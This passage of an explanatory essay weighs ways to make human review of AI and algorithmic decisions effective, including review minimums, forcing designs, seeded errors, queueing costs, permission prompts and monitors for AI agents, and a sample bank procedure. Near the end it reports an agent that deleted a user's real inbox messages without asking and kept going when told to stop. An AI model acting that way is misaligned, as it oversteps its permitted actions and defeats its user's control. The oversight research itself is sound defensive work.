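A delay can also come before the advice appears. In 2019, Park and colleagues reported that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it responded slowly. One plausible reason is that the wait gives people time to think about the problem before they see an answer. Buçinca and colleagues later tested a similar waiting period. A locked button works differently, because the reviewer has already seen the proposal and may spend the wait finding reasons to accept it. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, reconsidering for longer made people more likely to follow the AI.

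A slow answer may also change how much people trust a system without giving them any new information. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a language model's answers, and ratings were highest at about 9 seconds. The paper cites earlier research in which people judged slow algorithmic advice more accurate because they took the delay as a sign of deliberation.

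*Worth the Wait?* (2026) summarises a finding by Efendić and colleagues that people see slowness as a sign of effort, but give algorithms little credit for it because they assume prediction is easy for a machine. Designers also worry that a slow answer seems less reliable whatever its content. These effects concern impressions, so they don't show whether a delay helps people catch wrong answers. If a bank displayed "analysing" for nine seconds before proposing a rejection, its clerks might trust the proposal more even though the software had done no extra work.

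### Queues, easy cases and emergencies

Longer reviews also delay the cases behind them, which matters for the fourth premise. Suppose that cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and one reviewer takes *s* minutes on average, with review times that vary widely. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is:

W = s/(1 − λs)

If one reviewer receives 20 cases per hour and each takes two minutes to review, the average wait for a decision is six minutes. The wait rises to 15 minutes if each review takes two and a half minutes, and to 42 if it takes 2.8. At three minutes the reviewer has no slack, and the queue grows without limit. A minimum makes review times more even, which shortens the queue somewhat, but a small increase in review time still causes a long delay when reviewers are already busy.

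An organisation can avoid the queue by leaving some cases unreviewed. With a one-minute minimum, the 50 moderators with 40,000 posts a day could review at most 24,000, so at least 16,000 would get no review. Delaying a loan decision is usually less serious than delaying a scan for a patient with a suspected stroke, so a minimum that is worthwhile for loans can be dangerous for stroke scans.

A uniform minimum also makes reviewers spend most of their time on cases that don't need it. In the earlier example, the bank had 25 obvious errors and 25 buried ones among 1,000 cases. Raising the review time from 20 seconds to a minute would catch six or seven more errors and take 11 more hours. The clerks could instead use those extra hours to lengthen the review of 235 cases to 190 seconds each and keep the rest at 20. That would catch more errors than the uniform minimum if the 235 cases contained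 at least 11 of the 25 buried ones. So if the bank can predict even moderately well which cases contain buried errors, it should lengthen only those reviews. If it chose the 235 cases at random, the uniform minimum would catch more errors.

Emergencies are the clearest reason for an exception. If a system needs human consent to act, a lock on approval prevents it from acting until the lock ends. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. A one-minute lock would have saved the airmen, but it would have left the crew defenceless against a real missile.

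An emergency button could release the lock, though hurried reviewers might start pressing it on ordinary cases. The organisation would need to record each use and check whether there was an emergency. Under a veto rule, the equivalent of a lock is a minimum delay before the machine acts. A bank could easily hold its rejection letters overnight, but the delay wouldn't give reviewers a reason to read the files.

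### Four forms of the rule

Organisations can set a minimum review time for each case, limit the workload, require enough staff, or investigate fast reviews. Reviewers or employers can get around each of these rules in a different way.

| Form | What it controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Locked button** | The time before each approval | The reviewer waits without looking |
| **Daily cap** | The largest number of cases per reviewer | The reviewer rushes some cases or finishes early |
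| **Staffing ratio** | The average time available | The employer adds other duties, or reviewers leave the time unused |
| **Audit threshold** | Which fast approvals someone checks afterwards | Reviewers wait until just past the threshold, or nobody acts on the findings |

A locked button is the only one of the four that prevents an eight-second approval in every case. It suits decisions that are rare, hard to reverse and not urgent, where an extra minute does little harm. It should come with a specific task for that minute, since the seven-minute colonoscopy policy added time without increasing detection. It wastes the most time on routine cases, and an expert who spots a misplaced decimal in three seconds has to wait as long as everyone else.

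A daily cap gives reviewers more freedom to spend time where they need it. The cytology rules also close some loopholes. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine only half the daily maximum, and New York counts slides from every laboratory where a person works. Employers can still treat the cap as a target. Faison stresses that 100 slides is an upper limit, not an expected level of productivity, and supervisors must set an individual limit for each screener. Nobody imposed a quota on the three screeners in the experiment, but they set their own, and two used a timer to keep pace.

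A staffing ratio puts the duty on the employer. The American Society of Cytopathology's recommendation does this by applying to the laboratory's average, so a laboratory with 1,400 counted slides a day would need at least 20 screeners. A ratio for mixed work has to reflect the difficulty of the cases, since a CT scan can take 25 minutes to report and an X-ray about one. Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits* describes a proposal by the radiologist Frank Lexa for shifts of at most ten hours and hourly limits that depend on the type of scan. A ratio is the right remedy when the workload prevents proper reviews, but it would not change how the clerk with four cases a day reviews them if he or she confirms each in eight seconds.

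No law, technical standard or military proposal appears to set a minimum number of seconds or minutes for approving an AI system's recommendations. The cytology cap is the nearest equivalent, because it applies when AI selects the images. At 200 cases in an eight-hour day, it leaves an average of 2.4 minutes per case. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* also requires users to review the whole gallery of selected images before they decide. The gallery normally shows 30 images, with more available, so the fastest reader's median of 46 seconds allowed about 1.5 seconds per image.

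Using review time as an audit threshold requires the fewest assumptions about how long a review should take. The 2015 American colonoscopy guidance took this approach, with detection rates as its preferred measure of quality. It treated a short withdrawal as a sign of poor technique only in doctors who were already finding too few adenomas. Fast doctors with high detection rates did not have to slow down.

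A bank could do the same by having a second clerk review a sample of the approvals that took less than ten seconds. If these contain no more errors than the rest, the bank doesn't need to intervene. It should also check some slow approvals, because clerks who know the threshold may simply wait until it has passed before approving. The logs can also matter in lawsuits. The ACR Bulletin, a magazine for American radiologists, cites a $2 million settlement reached after a radiologist's subpoenaed keystrokes revealed lax reading.

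An audit's main weakness is that it comes after the decision. A bank can reopen a rejected application, but nobody can undo a military strike or recover a deleted file that has no backup. For irreversible actions, a short lock on approval combined with a check of specific evidence may be worth the extra time. Where mistakes are reversible and reviewers handle hundreds of cases a day, an audit would usually catch more errors per hour of work than making every reviewer wait.

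## Design rules other than a minimum time

A reviewer can wait out a minimum time without reading the file. Other rules change what reviewers see, when they see it and which cases they get, or test whether they notice errors.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A bank could hide the software's proposal until the clerk records her own decision. This is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes a person think through the case. Doctors use others, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

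*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient in about a quarter of the meals. In one design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed "AI is processing the image". In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

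| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong answer** | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| **Found the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. They recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the 30-second wait may have worked about as well as answering first. During that wait, participants had only the meal to look at, unlike a clerk with a locked "confirm" button.

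People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also tended to trust and like a design less when they did better with it on cases the AI got wrong. These correlations don't show that the better designs caused the dislike, and average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower for the forcing designs. Still, a bank that lets its clerks choose their favorite screen could end up with one that helps them catch fewer errors.

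Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. The designs worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar difference in how often people chose the best replacement ingredient, but people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't both became much better at finding the ingredient to remove.

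Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's answer may protect them from its errors only until they see it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and rated the guilt of three defendants as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also rated each defendant, and its rating of the third contradicted the statements. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. But when the first group then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer.

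Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating when it was in front of them, while 67 fell back on "medium". Hiding the AI's answer permanently would also deprive people of its help when it is right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of the people who had seen its ratings judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't.

AI advice also influences experts who have first judged alone. In a statistical model of the final estimates that Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists made without a countdown, their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41.

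A bank that asks clerks to judge each application before seeing the software's proposal should keep their first answers on record. If a clerk changes "lend" to "reject" after seeing the proposal, she may have learned something from it, or it may have led her to abandon a correct answer. Someone else could review those cases.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

That second person needs to review the case without seeing any earlier answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A colleague's answer might have less influence than an AI's, but assuming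 it has none would be risky.

If two clerks each catch 60% of the errors independently, and either can stop a rejection, together they catch:

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 84%

False refusals also rise, from 4% to nearly 8%. The gain in errors caught is smaller if the clerks tend to miss the same ones. If a quarter of the errors can't be detected from the file and each clerk catches 80% of the rest, each still catches 60% overall, but the pair catches only 72%.

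Giving one clerk twice as long can catch as many errors as adding a second clerk. On the illustrative catch-rate curve, two separate 70-second reviews catch about 80% of the errors, and so does one 140-second review. A second reviewer adds more when some clerks don't use their time. If half the clerks never open the files, the bank can catch at most 45% of the errors with one reviewer per case. With two clerks chosen at random, at least one reads the file in three out of four cases, and the maximum rises to about 68%.

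This arithmetic holds only if people work as hard in pairs as they do alone. Each clerk may relax because the other will also look. Students in Skitka's study made as many errors in pairs as alone, although the pairs worked side by side rather than separately.

### Fewer and better chosen reviews

Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a hospital group in Tennessee, ran a ten-step programme called Clickbusters to reduce the number of decisions that interrupt its doctors. According to *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, staff examined an alert's data and the clinical evidence for it, looked for improvements and discussed them with the people affected. They then made the changes in a test version and evaluated them.

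*Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* describes a six-month review of alert criteria with 28 clinicians in 2020, apparently part of the same programme. The researchers also built software that learned from doctors' responses to alerts in 2019 and suggested narrower criteria. The suggestions that experts accepted would have removed 9.3% of the alerts. The clinicians had already thought of some of these changes, which suggests that the software could find more alerts to remove at a hospital without such thorough reviews.

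The 9.3% figure is based on alerts, so it doesn't show whether patients were better off. Removing alerts that doctors ignore could also remove one they should have acted on. Suppose 100 of 1,100 alerts deserve action and doctors act on 50 of those. If the hospital removes 500 alerts, including five important ones, doctors must act on at least 51 of the remaining 95 important alerts for patients to benefit. That would raise their response rate on important alerts from 50% to about 54%, which is plausible if they start reading alerts again, but someone would have to measure it.

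An organisation can also choose which cases to review by how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could reverse it. The expected harm of an error that gets past the reviewer is:

H = qU + (1 − q)L

L is the harm if nobody reverses the error, U is the cost of reversing it, and *q* is the chance that someone notices in time. If an error would do €1,000 of harm and there is a 90% chance that someone notices and reverses it for €10, H is €109. With the bank's illustrative values, the best review time falls from 269 seconds to 136. Deleting a file that has a backup therefore needs a shorter review than deleting one without, but only if somebody would miss the file before the backup expires.

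If the software puts a dangerous case in the safe group, nobody will look at it, so a reviewer should also check a random sample of the cases that skip review.

### Showing the consequence

Reviewers often have to work out for themselves what an action would do. Hossain and colleagues tested four permission prompts, and the best one gave users this information. It quoted the user's original instruction, named the exact tool, file and recipient, and described the combined effect in one sentence. In the invoice case, that sentence stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The prompt left the user to decide whether the action broke the instruction, and linked each claim to the steps behind it.

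These facts came from a recorder outside the agent that logged its actions, so they were evidence independent of the agent's own account. A full log contained the same facts in chronological order, so any difference between the two prompts came from how they presented the facts.

That difference is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence prompt than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence for giving reviewers the history is stronger, since most of the improvement over a short description came with the full log.

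The consequence prompt didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt, perhaps because one sentence can't explain a long chain.

A summary can also be wrong. In a separate test, the monitor that produces these summaries detected 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. It detected 86% of the violations that built up over several steps when it had full records, but 64% when some records were missing. Nobody has tested whether reviewers notice an incorrect summary. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the original invoice rows is therefore probably more useful than a longer explanation.

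### Rules the user writes in advance

A user who doesn't want to judge every action can decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with a third group of 35 people in the simulated day of 18 actions. Before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

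| | Approve every action | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| **Total time, including writing the rules** | 142 seconds | 129 seconds |
| **Actions beyond the task that were blocked** | 60% | 40% |

The rules removed about seven prompts per person but blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the task, by an adjusted 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). The saving in time could be due to chance. The saving might be clearer over a longer day, since people write the rules only once.

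The main problem was that people seldom decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the prompts about actions beyond the task. People who had to approve every action approved only 40% of the same kinds of request. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, people approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

It isn't clear why writing rules made people more permissive. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. The prompts they saw also left out the actions that stricter people had blocked with "never". That omission can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead even when those automatic blocks are counted.

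"Never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions, but they also blocked 11 that the task required. A "never" rule was an easier choice for reading private information, since the task didn't require it, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one. They didn't know in advance what the task would require, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open.

A standing rule also depends on software to recognise which actions it covers. In Yan's separate test of a classifier, a "never" rule would have let through 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Narrower rules might work better. For example, after a user approves several messages to one colleague, the software could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about messages to everyone else.

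### When nobody answers in time

An approval step also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer hasn't decided by the deadline. Refusing is the better default if the expected harm from acting without review exceeds the expected cost of holding up a correct proposal:

pL > (1 − p)D

*p* is the system's error rate, L is the harm from a wrong action and D is the harm from refusing a correct one. If 5% of rejections are wrong and each does €1,000 of harm, the bank should hold unreviewed rejections as long as holding a correct one costs less than about €53. For a Patriot crew facing a real missile, D includes the loss of their own lives, so refusal is not a safe default.

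The closest experiment tested refusal by default when evidence was missing, rather than when a reviewer missed a deadline. Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block any action that it classified as a violation or couldn't assess. Out of 120 runs containing an attack, this cut the number with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one AI agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When some of the records were missing, though, an agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks. Refusal by default therefore blocks little legitimate work only if the reviewer usually gets the evidence in time.

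Some organisations could instead let the action go ahead after a delay and make it reversible. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel, and an undo option afterwards. None of these experiments tested this design. It would increase *q* in the formula for expected harm, but only if the user watches the countdown or notices the result. A user can cancel an email while it waits in the outbox for a minute, but can't recall it once the recipient has read it.

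The agent also mustn't control the pause. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without asking and didn't stop when she told it to. A separate program that moves deleted messages to a recoverable folder would have protected her even though the agent ignored both instructions.

### Seeded errors

Airports have long been able to test whether reviewers notice rare problems. Threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to look for it as she would for a real weapon, and the airport records whether she finds it.

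The method measures changes that ordinary records would miss. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer of these images after ten minutes. Their detection rate dropped by 2% at first and then fell faster as the shift went on.

Seeded errors may also keep reviewers alert. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) cites research in which projected threats improved screeners' attention and detection. One likely reason is that they make targets less rare. The experiment by Becker and colleagues supports this explanation, since extra displays with known targets helped people find the real ones. If five of a bank's 1,000 proposals are wrong, adding 20 seeded errors raises the share of wrong cases from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

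A few seeds are not enough to measure one person's catch rate precisely. A clerk who catches 16 of 20 has a catch rate of 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results, using a large set of threats that represents what screeners must find, and allowing for difficulty, since a knife is harder to see in a crowded bag.

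The measured rate will be too high if reviewers recognise the seeds as tests or if the seeds are easier than real errors. Past mistakes found through appeals make good seeds, but they can't represent kinds of error nobody has found yet. The bank also has to count false refusals. Approving a seed must have no real effect, as in Anthropic's test.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

All of these rules assume that better oversight makes an automated system more acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that this assumption can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the policies require. If people can't, Green argues, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe and allows governments to adopt it. It also moves the blame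 from the officials who chose the system to the employee who used it.

One of his examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed poor investigative work, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If officers rejected 90% of the wrong matches and none of the correct ones, about ten wrong matches and four correct ones would remain out of every 100, so most of the people police pursued would still be the wrong people.

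Green also doubts that encouraging people to overrule a system will help, because people often overrule correct advice. He points out that reviewers have a harder job than it seems. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green's alternative has two stages. An agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show, with experiments, that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body must then approve that justification before the agency uses the system. He suggests testing the arrangement on ordinary people first, then on the professionals who would use it, and monitoring it after launch.

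Seeded testing can provide much of this proof. Before launch, an agency could give reviewers a mix of wrong and correct proposals, publish the share of wrong ones they caught and the number of correct ones they refused, and abandon the plan if the results are poor. To show that the algorithm improves decisions, it would also need a group to judge the same cases without the algorithm. Someone outside the agency should choose the cases, since an agency that wants to launch has a reason to pick easy ones.

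The reply answers the first part of Green's objection better than the second. A test can show that reviewers catch errors, but not that the system should exist. Green argues that some uses, such as predictive policing, would be unjust even if they were perfectly accurate, and that effective oversight would make them harder to oppose. Whether he is right about those uses is a moral and political question that has to be settled before the test. A seeded test is most useful where people accept the system's purpose, such as deciding whom a bank can lend to, and disagree only about whether the review works.

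### A specification for one approval step

The bank could combine several of these rules for one group of cases, the rejections that rely on a fall in the customer's income. (The figures are illustrative, and a real bank would need its own.)

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| **Cases** | About 200 proposed rejections a month, after automatic checks for impossible dates and similar mistakes |
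| **Reviewer** | A credit officer who can stop a rejection and telephone the employer, and whose pay doesn't depend on speed |
| **First screen** | The application, payslips and employer's notes, without the proposal; the officer records "lend" or "reject" |
| **Second screen** | The proposal and its main reason in one sentence, with a link to the original document |
| **Change from "lend" to "reject"** | A second officer decides from the file without seeing either answer |
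| **Expected time** | Six minutes per file, with no minimum |
| **If nobody decides in time** | The bank holds the letter |
| **Seeded errors** | 20 a month, adapted from rejections that the bank later reversed |
| **Required catch rate** | 80%, with false refusals of no more than 5% |
| **Responsible manager** | The head of credit risk, who chose the software and sets the workload |

The bank should base the figure of six minutes per file on timing several officers on ordinary days. At that rate, 220 files, including the seeds, take 22 hours a month, and 15 second opinions would add an hour and a half. The bank should schedule about 30 hours so that officers have time to telephone employers and recover from mistakes.

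If 10 of the 200 rejections are wrong, officers who catch 80% of the errors will stop eight, at a cost of about €106 each. They might also wrongly stop nine or ten correct rejections. The step is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong rejection does more harm than €106 plus about 1.2 times the harm of a loan the bank should have refused.

Before launch, the officers review 100 wrong rejections and 400 correct ones, which takes about 50 hours. They pass if they stop at least 87 of the wrong ones and no more than 20 of the correct ones. The bar is 87 because a team with a true catch rate of 80% would reach it by luck less than 5% of the time, while a team with a true rate of 90% would reach it about 88% of the time. Errors are more common in this test than in daily work, so passing it doesn't guarantee the same catch rate later.

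After launch, the bank acts if officers catch fewer than 13 of the month's 20 seeds. A team that still catches 80% of seeds would fall below 13 in about 3% of months, while a team that had slipped to 50% would fall below it in 87% of months. The bank pools five months of results to detect a smaller decline.

When the team misses the target, the head of credit risk stops all rejections of this kind the same day. Officers decide new applications without the software, and other staff review the past month's rejections again. The bank then compares the seeds that officers caught with those they missed. If officers rushed the missed ones because of their workload, the bank gives them fewer files. If they spent the full six minutes and still missed them, the bank changes the evidence on the screen or how officers can get it. The software returns only after the officers pass a new 500-case test.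 If they fail that too, the bank stops using the software for these rejections.
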